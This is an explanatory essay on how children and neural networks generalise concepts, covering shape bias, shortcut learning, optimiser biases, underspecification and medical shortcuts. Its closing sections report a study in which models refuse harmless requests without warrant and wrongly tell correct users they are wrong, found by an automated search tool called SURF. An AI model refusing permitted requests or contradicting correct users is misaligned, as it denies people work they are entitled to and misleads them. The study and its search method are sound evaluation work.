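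Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found in 1988 that two-year-olds extend the name of an object to things of the same shape rather than to things of the same texture, size or colour. This shape bias is relevant to machines because many image networks favour texture instead. People's shape bias is flexible. Sandeep Prasada and colleagues showed adults solid things made of unfamiliar materials and asked whether to call each one "a blicket" (a kind of object) or "some blicket" (a material). Adults tended to choose "a blicket" for a regular shape and "some blicket" for an irregular one. But they switched to "a blicket" when they saw several things with the same irregular shape, or learned that the shape had a use. People seem to rely on shape when they think it is not accidental.

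Children can also generalise by kind rather than appearance. Susan Gelman and Markman told four-year-olds one fact about a bird and a different fact about a bat, then asked which was true of a second bird that looked more like the bat. Over a series of such questions, the children answered according to the kind of animal about 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the age of four, many children expect things of the same kind to share properties that can't be seen.

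The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that some of this understanding, which she calls core knowledge, begins in infancy. On her view, infants expect objects to hold together, move along continuous paths and affect each other only on contact, and they expect agents to act towards goals. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two short rods, as if they had expected one object. In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested expectations about agents by showing infants of six and nine months a hand that reached repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapping the toys' places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old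 place than when it reached for the same toy in its new place.

Critics question whether infants' longer looks show an expectation or only a response to something new, and infants can learn a lot by four months. For word learning, it matters more that this knowledge comes before the first words than whether it is innate. A child who already divides a scene into whole objects has little reason to think a new word means the front half of a dog. The four-year-olds who treated three similar toys as three pieces of evidence also had to see them as three separate objects. Someone who sees a hull and the sea under it as separate things is unlikely to think "boat" means both together.

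### Reasoning about the person who chose the examples

Dare Baldwin and colleagues showed in the 1990s that when an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!", an 18-month-old who is looking at another toy will follow the adult's gaze and take the word to name the thing in the bucket. Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton had an adult announce "Let's glip the doll", do one thing and say "Oops!", then do another and say "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action, whereas a learner who linked words with whatever happened next would have chosen the first. Some psychologists think shifts of attention alone can explain parts of this evidence, but they would have to explain why children who hear "Oops!" take the word to mean the next action instead.

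Children also take account of the words a speaker could have used. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues) describes how children who hear a new word and see one familiar and one unfamiliar object tend to assume that the word refers to the unfamiliar one. One explanation is that a speaker who meant the familiar object would have used its familiar name. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) included the speaker's purpose in a formal model of word learning, in which a speaker first intends to refer to something present and then chooses words for it. The learner infers the most probable vocabulary from many such occasions.

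The size principle can follow from assuming that a speaker is helpful. Suppose the speaker wants to single out one toy in a row and prefers words that fit few of the others, so they are five times as likely to use a word that fits two toys as one that fits ten. A listener who expects this will give each possible meaning a likelihood proportional to 1/|h|, even though nothing was drawn at random.

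Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether learners generalise a word differently depending on who chose the examples. In one condition the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each a fep. In the other she named only the first, and the child had to find two more feps to win a sticker. These children chose objects that looked like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that they were right. Both groups saw essentially the same three labelled objects. Children for whom the experimenter had chosen all three applied the word only to objects of that narrow type, while those who had chosen two themselves extended it to the wider category. Adults did the same. The Bayesian account implies this result, because a child's own cautious choices are no evidence of how far the word extends.

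Relying on a teacher can lead learners to miss what the teacher doesn't show. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several functions. Children explored the toy less and found fewer of its other functions when an adult deliberately demonstrated one than when the adult seemed to discover it by accident. The children apparently assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

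### Three reasons why people agree

Two people who both call the dinghy on its trailer a boat may share the knowledge that boats travel by road and that this one can go back in the water. They also have similar senses and needs. Both see the hull as a single thing, and both might want it to carry them across a lake. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that in people and animals, the tendency to extend a response from one stimulus to another falls off roughly exponentially with the perceived distance between them. Two creatures that perceive these distances differently can therefore both follow his law and still group things differently. Finally, each person can consider what the people who collected the photographs were trying to convey.

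People with the same knowledge can have different needs, and one person can understand what another intends without sharing the need behind it. A marine biologist and a fish merchant may know the same facts about a catch and still sort it differently, because one is interested in species and the other in price. If the biologist asks the merchant to sort the fish for her, he can do it her way once he understands what she wants, even if he doesn't share her interest. This is relevant to McDowell's doubt that an outsider to human concerns could apply a word like "cruel" to new cases. An outsider who understood the concern well enough to reason about it might be able to apply the word without feeling the concern, though judging cruelty is much harder than sorting fish.

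### How much do people differ?

People agree about concepts less than they think. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one target, either a common animal or a well-known politician. They asked which of two others was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so the answers were not random. The researchers then grouped people with similar patterns of answers and found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal, and more for the politicians. They estimate that the chance of two random people sharing a concept of an animal is between 14 and 70 per cent, depending on the animal.

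They also report that agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for some concepts. These figures are hard to interpret, because if a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The lower figures must therefore come from a stricter measure than simple agreement, and they don't show that people disagree about most things.

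The questions were also very different from ordinary uses of the words. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which birds are finches. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on research by Martin Hebart and colleagues, reports that people share a mental representation of objects built on a small number of meaningful dimensions. This is compatible with the differences Marti and colleagues found, because a model of pooled judgments captures what people have in common.

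Participants greatly overestimated how many others would agree with them. Over most of the range they guessed about two thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone else gave. Such misjudgments can go unnoticed because, as *Avoiding Conflict* argues, speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. Disagreement also tends to be greater for unusual cases. In the linguist William Labov's study of cups and bowls, people disagreed more about odd shapes than typical ones. So people often disagree about the cases where a learner's rule is most in doubt.

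Marti and colleagues describe their participants as relatively homogeneous and expect more variety across cultures. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared American and Japanese speakers in 1997. Both groups extended new names for complex objects by shape, but for simple solid shapes, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, the Americans relied on shape much more than the Japanese did. English speakers have to choose between "a blicket" and "some blicket", while Japanese speakers do not, which may partly explain the difference.

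Familiarity also varies. *Naming in a multilingual context* describes a test in which speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India, named 669 pictures of things. For six pictures, including a tumble dryer and a burglar alarm, nobody named the intended concept. For the other 663, an average of 91 per cent of answers matched the intended concept, although 16 pictures scored below 20 per cent. So speakers usually named these everyday concepts as intended, and the failures were concentrated in a few pictures.

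### What can count as the human answer?

To generalise as people do, a system needs different targets for different cases. Almost everyone would call the dinghy on its trailer a boat, so a system that classifies it otherwise is clearly not generalising as they do. People disagree about whether the surfboard is a boat. A system could match that spread of opinion by predicting what share of people would say yes, but a test that accepts only the majority's answer would mark it wrong for giving the same answer as a large minority.

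When something practical depends on the answer, people often choose the answer that fits their purpose. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court decided that a tomato counts as a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one. A harbour office that charges only for boats afloat has its own purpose, so most people's answer is just a sensible first guess.

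The office may not realise that it has to explain this. If its staff overestimate agreement as much as the participants in the animal study did, they will think some of their judgments are too obvious to mention. They could find out which ones by separately labelling the same fifty unusual photographs and comparing their answers.

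## What decides which generalisation a neural network adopts?

A child who learns the word "boat" already sees the hull and the sea as separate things. The boat detector's parameters start as random numbers, so only training can lead it to one rule rather than another. Training strongly favours some rules over others, depending on the network's architecture, the method that adjusts its parameters, the order and mix of the data, and how easily the network can read each feature from the input.

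### A calculation with water and hulls

Suppose the detector receives just two numbers about each photograph. The first is 3 if there is water and −3 if there is none. The second is 1 if there is a hull and −1 if there is none. (Water gets the larger number because it usually fills more of the picture.) Leave out the 200 awkward photographs, so that every boat is on water and all water has a boat on it. The detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "boat" if the total is above zero:

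score = a · water + b · hull.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. A boat at sea has the inputs 3 and 1, so it raises a by three times as much as b. A car in a street has the inputs −3 and −1 and needs a lower score, so it also raises a by three times as much as b. The weights therefore stay in the proportion 3 to 1 however long the training lasts. With a = 3 and b = 1, the scores are:

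| Photograph | Water | Hull | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at sea | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | boat |
| Car in a street | −3 | −1 | −9 − 1 = −10 | not a boat |
| Empty lake | 3 | −1 | 9 − 1 = 8 | boat |
| Dinghy on a trailer | −3 | 1 | −9 + 1 = −8 | not a boat |

The labels did not favour water. Weights of 0 and 10 would also get the lake and the dinghy right, and would give every training photograph the same score as the learned weights of 3 and 1. Gradient descent from zero favours water because its signal is larger. Of all the weights that give the training photographs a score of 10 or −10, it finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 10 for the weights 3 and 1, and 100 for the weights 0 and 10.

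The result depends on the starting weights. If the detector began with a weight of 0 on water and 10 on hulls, its errors would already be tiny and training would hardly change it. This is one reason why pretraining can matter so much. Adding a single empty lake labelled "not a boat" to the training data would also help, because it would push the water weight down and the hull weight up. With unlimited training, this two-weight detector would end up relying on hulls, but a large network could memorise the lake as an exception instead.

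### How one feature starves another

If training stops at a score of 10 and water has strength s, the hull weight ends at 10/(s² + 1). This weight is 10 when water gives no signal, 5 when water is as strong as the hull, and 1 when water has strength 3. Hulls predict the labels perfectly in all three cases, but the detector gives them less weight as the water signal gets stronger.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a case like this, in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, a photograph's influence on the parameters is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the score in favour of its correct label. This factor is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007 at a score of 5. So once the network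 reaches scores of 5 using water alone, each photograph has less than a seventieth of its original influence, even if the network has barely begun to learn about hulls. The paper proves, for very wide networks and under simplifying assumptions, that strengthening the stronger of two linked features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

An experiment with handwritten digits supports this explanation. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and the researchers coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. The researchers also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that relied on shape alone could reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training reached 91.1 per cent on the training digits and 23.7 per cent on the test. The researchers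 then added a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the training examples stop changing it. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent that a network reached on grey digits. The network still learned the colours but now learned the shapes as well, so learning colour had apparently kept it from learning shape. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test condition, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use.

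The same paper discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no further errors on the book, so it gets no training signal to learn chess. Following the arrows does no harm as long as new positions also have them, and it may keep the network from fitting accidental details of the games.

### The optimiser

The optimiser is the method that turns errors into parameter changes. Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, rescales these changes. In its simplest form, it moves every weight by the same amount. In the boat calculation, both weights would then reach 2.5. The empty lake would score 7.5 − 2.5 = 5, so the detector would still detect a boat, but by a smaller margin.

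*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95 per cent of the time. On the group of test images where the networks did worst, networks trained with SGD got 0.8 per cent right and those trained with Adam got 14.2 per cent. Retraining only the last layer, on images in which the digit was no longer a useful clue, raised the figures to 71 per cent for SGD and 85 per cent for Adam. Before this retraining, both kinds of network had evidently learned a good deal about vehicles but used little of it in their answers.

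An optimiser with a weaker bias towards simple features is not always better, despite Adam's advantage in these tests. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4. In their analysis, SGD learns features one by one, the strongest first, while Muon learns them all at once. They trained networks on handwritten digits and added to each image a bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. On identical data, the SGD network relied more on the digit's shape, and the Muon network relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel much brighter, it became the strongest feature, and the SGD network did worse than the Muon network on digits without it.

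Another of their experiments shows that learning one feature at a time can help a network generalise. The network had to turn each of four numbers into a fixed output. There were seven notations for the numbers and seven channels for the answers, but the network saw only 14 of the 49 combinations of notation and channel during training. When trained with SGD, it also gave correct answers for the other 35. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but failed on the rest, because it had memorised each pairing separately.

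### Architecture and the availability of features

*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard biases, which prevent a network from representing some functions, from soft ones, which only steer it towards others. Most preferences for one feature over another are soft. The two-weight boat detector has a hard bias, because no pair of weights makes it output "boat" for both the empty lake and the dinghy on its trailer. The shared filters of a convolutional network make an object's position harder to use, but the network can still detect position from the blank border that designers usually add around an image. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that such a network could not have told stars from moons by position was therefore too strong.

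In 2020 Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that when two image features predicted the label equally well, a network usually came to represent the one that was easier to read from it before training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often, and mixed both into inputs of 100 numbers. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. After training each network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on 900 points that covered all combinations of the two features. They measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more the network relied on the shortcut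 than the best possible classifier would.

When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had more of this bias on the same data, while linear models, such as the two-weight boat detector, had little. This is compatible with the boat calculation because the two features often disagreed in these data, so the examples themselves determined the best weights. A linear model can offset a signal three times as large with a third of the weight, but the examples don't require this when water and hulls always occur together.

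Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network relies more on the feature with the larger product a · μ, where a is the strength of the signal and μ increases with predictivity (1.28 for a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time). If hulls have strength 1 and are right 90 per cent of the time, water at strength 3 dominates as long as it is right more than about 67 per cent of the time. The rule gives only which feature dominates, not by how much, and their experiments used far larger differences in strength, such as 64 to 1.

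In pictures, size has a similar effect. When a large circle and a small square both indicated the label by their colour, a standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the circle, even when it was less reliable than the square. Networks trained on birds against land or water also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. They identified birds on unexpected backgrounds more accurately when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took out its colour. Something similar probably happened with boats in the Fisher-vector classifier, although that was an older kind of system. Agents trained on rewards can also come to rely on the more conspicuous of two features.

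Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut had higher measured availability when it was more closely correlated with the label.

### A preference for simple functions

A network with random parameters already computes some function, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured how probable each function is. Their inputs had seven bits, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2^128 ways to label them. They drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times, and simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. As Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues had proposed in 2018, the probability of a function f fell off roughly as

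P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. They estimated this with a measure based on file compression, applied to the function's table of labels.

There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so this bias just offsets their growing number and gives every level of complexity about the same total probability. With a weaker bias, such as a probability that fell as 2^(−K/2), level K would receive about 2^(K/2) in total, and functions of complexity 60 would together be about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20.

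Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions in one type of network by drawing its starting parameters from a wider range. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors on them, although 2^64 functions fit those 64 labels. When the target function was simple, the version with the stronger bias did well on the other 64 inputs and the version with the weaker bias did much worse. Both did badly when the target was complex. They found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs. They also cite evidence that SGD mostly finds the same functions as choosing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training data.

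This explains much of why networks that could memorise their training data pass held-out tests at all, which was the researchers' question. It does not predict whether a network will learn to recognise boats or water. Of the 64 labellings that fitted two examples earlier in the report, "hull", "water" and "sunshine" each copy a single input. A network with random parameters treats its inputs alike, so it is equally likely to compute any of the three.

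### Simple in which language?

When the inputs are pixels, the three rules are no longer equally simple, and a rule that is simple for people is not always simple for a network. People immediately understand the rule "answer yes if an odd number of these twenty switches are up", and a programmer can write it in one line. Such rules, called parities, are very hard for networks to learn by gradient descent, because every switch affects the answer and no smaller group of switches gives any information about it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof that, for networks with one hidden layer, the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of switches, though it also cites methods that learn parities when some inputs are more common than others. It also reports a recent finding that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are so strongly biased towards simple functions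 that researchers can construct noisy data from which they fail to learn the right rule.

Transformers typically learn the effects of single inputs or small groups before those of larger combinations, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). In a photograph of a boat, a patch of ripples is informative by itself, whereas a hull is a particular arrangement of many patches. People can describe a boat as something that carries people over water, but that description is short only for someone who already has the ideas of carrying, people and water.

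A simple solution can even be a warning sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work is most likely a shortcut. This is reasonable for object recognition, though some hard problems have simple answers.

### The order and mix of the data

More data can make a complicated rule worthwhile. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule and a record of its errors. Suppose the water rule takes 100 bits to describe and the boat rule takes 2,000. The water rule is wrong for 2 per cent of the original photographs, and recording which ones takes about 0.14 bits per photograph, averaged over all of them.

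| Photographs | Water rule and exceptions | Boat rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,514 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 2,929 bits | 2,000 bits |

On these invented figures, the theory predicts that a network will switch from the water rule to the boat rule at about 13,400 photographs. If the photographs contained no exceptions to the water rule, the network would keep that rule however many the designers collected. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly artificial data moved from simple to complex features as the theory predicts.

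The order in which a network learns features affects its internal representations even after it has learned all the features it needs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. The networks' internal representations remained biased towards some features, depending on how complex and how common the features were and which the network had learned first. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training on the harder feature first narrowed the gap between an easy feature and a hard one but did not close it. Being learned first therefore explains only part of the advantage of easy features.

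### Texture and shape

The best-known such bias is towards texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified objects mainly by texture, while people went by shape. Their test images combined conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Hermann and colleagues remark that such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Availability probably explains part of this bias, since texture often covers a large area. Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues later tested trained networks on images in which the conflicting texture also filled the background, and the networks relied more on shape as that background became fainter.

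Later research, summarised in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), found that the bias varies with a network's architecture and training and, in models that process both images and text, with the wording of the input. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared many kinds of model with people. Children aged four to six chose the shape in 88 per cent of cases. The researchers trained a standard convolutional network on images that imitated the gradual development of human sight. One version chose the shape 83 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4.3 percentage points. A milder version chose it 70 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose slightly. Networks trained this way had a stronger shape bias than every other current model tested, including vision-language models.

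*Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) made networks rely more on shape by training them on line drawings before colour photographs. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks relied mainly on texture, while those guided by language during training relied markedly more on shape. These experiments are good evidence that training can change the bias, but they used fairly small image collections, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

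A model that chooses the shape in such tests may still not recognise shapes as people do. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models recognised the shapes of familiar kinds of object far better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. A model may therefore call the elephant-skinned cat a cat because it has learned the outlines of cats, yet have trouble recognising an outline that has no name.

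## Why can test scores look good when the wrong concept was learned?

Half of the pictures in the designers' collection show a boat. Let p be the share of boat pictures that contain water, and r the share of the other pictures that do. The rule "answer yes if there is water" is then right in a share

½ · p + ½ · (1 − r)

of all cases. In the collection, p is 0.98 and r is 0.02, so the water rule scores 98 per cent. Suppose the detector then goes to work in a place where water is equally common with and without boats, so that r equals p. The formula now gives one half whatever p is, and the water rule does no better than a coin toss. The boat rule scores 100 per cent in both places.

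The designers cannot detect this with a held-out test, because the test estimates accuracy for the values of p and r in the training distribution. A bigger test only makes that estimate more precise. With 2,000 held-out photographs, the water rule will usually score within 0.6 percentage points of 98 per cent, and with 200,000 it will usually score within 0.06.

About 40 of the 2,000 held-out pictures are mismatched, showing a boat ashore or water without a boat, and a detector using the water rule gets all of them wrong. Another detector might recognise boats properly but miss 40 that are small or blurred, so both would score 98 per cent. Anyone who scored the mismatched pictures separately would see the difference, but they would first have to suspect that the detector was relying on water.

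Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into nested groups: all possible rules; those that fit the training examples; those that also pass a held-out test, including shortcuts; and the intended rules, which also work under changed conditions. They also tell an unpublished story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, although they had seemed to be using subtle differences in its colour, which rats see poorly.

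Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied a pneumonia-detection model using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, the model did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. This helped it predict pneumonia, which was more common in some hospitals than in others.

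Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 show pneumonia at the first hospital and 20 at the second. A program that recognised only the hospital would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 79 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Among X-rays from either hospital alone, the figure would be 50 per cent, no better than chance.

### Fifty networks with the same score

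Two networks can learn different things from identical data, even though shortcuts are often blamed on the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many models can do well in training and on held-out tests but behave differently elsewhere.

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper has only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, but the first gives a peak with 30 per cent of the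 population infected at once, and the second a peak of 4.5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

They then trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. Average accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Pixelation makes every picture harder to classify, which could explain the lower average but not why some copies of the network did so much better than others. The ordinary scores gave no useful indication of which copies would do better.

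Pretraining did not remove the spread. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had been pretrained on about 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2 per cent on the ordinary test, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 46.2 per cent on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Some shortcuts arise differently. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink can carry information that is missing from the rest of the photograph, so a model must use it to get the best held-out score, and training again with a new random seed will not help. In the boat collection, by contrast, no rule scores higher than the boat rule. That rule would pass a held-out test if training produced it, but so would many others.

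Their medical example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of fine-tuning, and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between the copies on these images than on the standard test of 3,712 images. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed clearly for the new type. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse model depending on the random start of fine-tuning.

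D'Amour and colleagues have weaker evidence on skin conditions, and they call this analysis exploratory. Ten copies of another model differed in accuracy within groups of patients sorted by skin type, but the differences were hard to explain by chance in only one of the four groups checked (p = 0.03). With four groups, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in nine.

A more recent case shows that a sensible model may be available even when test scores don't distinguish it from a flawed one. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Doctors expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced stage never improves a patient's chances. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both broke this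 rule, in very different ways. The researchers then asked clinicians which such rules should hold and built the answers into the tree model as constraints, without making its predictions less accurate.

### Tests that change something

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not measure. Designers can score groups within the test set separately, such as the boats ashore. They can also collect new pictures that differ in a known way, such as some from a boatyard. Researchers have built public benchmarks on this principle. Or designers can change one thing in a single picture and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tags.

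In each case somebody has to decide what to vary, which proved difficult in research on X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on a collection from a single region failed in the same way, although the researchers had expected such a collection to contain fewer misleading correlations.

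In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, researchers tried to remove the known shortcuts by not comparing children with adults, avoiding low-quality images taken from PDF files, and cropping each film to the lungs. The networks still detected signs of where a film came from. The researchers did not know what these signs were, but suggested that sicker patients may have been lying down, or that a COVID-19 ward may have had its own X-ray machine that left a recognisable trace.

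Language models with similar test scores can also rely on different shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some models, this preference followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3.

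### Post-training in chunks

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets. One may teach coding, another refusal of dangerous requests, and another the correction of false premises. Each also has its own style and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to use these features as cues for which behaviour to produce. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, a model may respond to formal language with code.

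Post-training examples show that a behaviour should sometimes occur, but rarely show where it should stop. For instance, examples in which an assistant contradicts mistaken users don't show what it should do when users are right, though a human trainee would hardly need to be told. This problem differs from the classic shortcut, where the right answer for each case is usually clear.

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar question, twenty times each. Haiku wrongly answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They saw no clear pattern in the wordings that failed. An arithmetic test that used only one of these wordings would give Haiku 0 or 100 per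 cent, and either score would be misleading.

### SURF, a search for failures

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such cases. It needs only the ability to send prompts to a model and read the replies. The user first describes a failure, such as "the assistant says the user is wrong when the user is right". SURF also needs a large pool of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query asks for a yes or no". The researchers had a language model extract these from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model from the institute Ai2. The search then repeats a cycle:

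1. SURF draws up to five attributes from the pool, at random in the first round, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It typically does this 360 times per round.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 (no failure) to 100. Scores above 70 are meant for clear failures.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
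5. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and draws attributes in proportion to these weights in the next round.

If two kept prompts that scored 90 and 80 both ask for a yes or no, that attribute has a weight of 170. An attribute that appears only in a prompt that scored 40 has a weight of 40, so SURF will draw it about a quarter as often. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, each with up to 20 rounds, because different searches settled on different kinds of prompt.

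They searched for five failures: refusing a harmless request, contradicting a user who was right, giving analysis that ignored a user's distress or other needs, writing unnecessary code, and including irrelevant mathematics. For each model and failure, they counted how many of the search's final 75 results were real failures.

| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
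| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These percentages come from a search for failures, so they do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. The 100 per cent for GPT-5.1 means that it refused all 75 of the search's final prompts without warrant, not that it refuses most harmless requests. The 15 searches each ran for 20 rounds of 360 prompts, which makes 108,000 prompts in total. A failure that occurred once in a thousand random prompts could therefore fill all 75 places even if the search did not improve from round to round.

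Comparisons between models are also uncertain. A low figure may mean that a model rarely fails in that way, or that SURF was bad at finding its failures. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and a judge may score answers like its own too highly.

However, the failures usually persisted when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. On average the models still failed in tens of per cent of cases, except in the search for irrelevant mathematics. The Claude models failed much less often when they also received the long standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for them, though some failures remained. People who use Claude through Anthropic's app would therefore probably see fewer of these failures than the table shows.

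### TURF and the causes in Tülu 3

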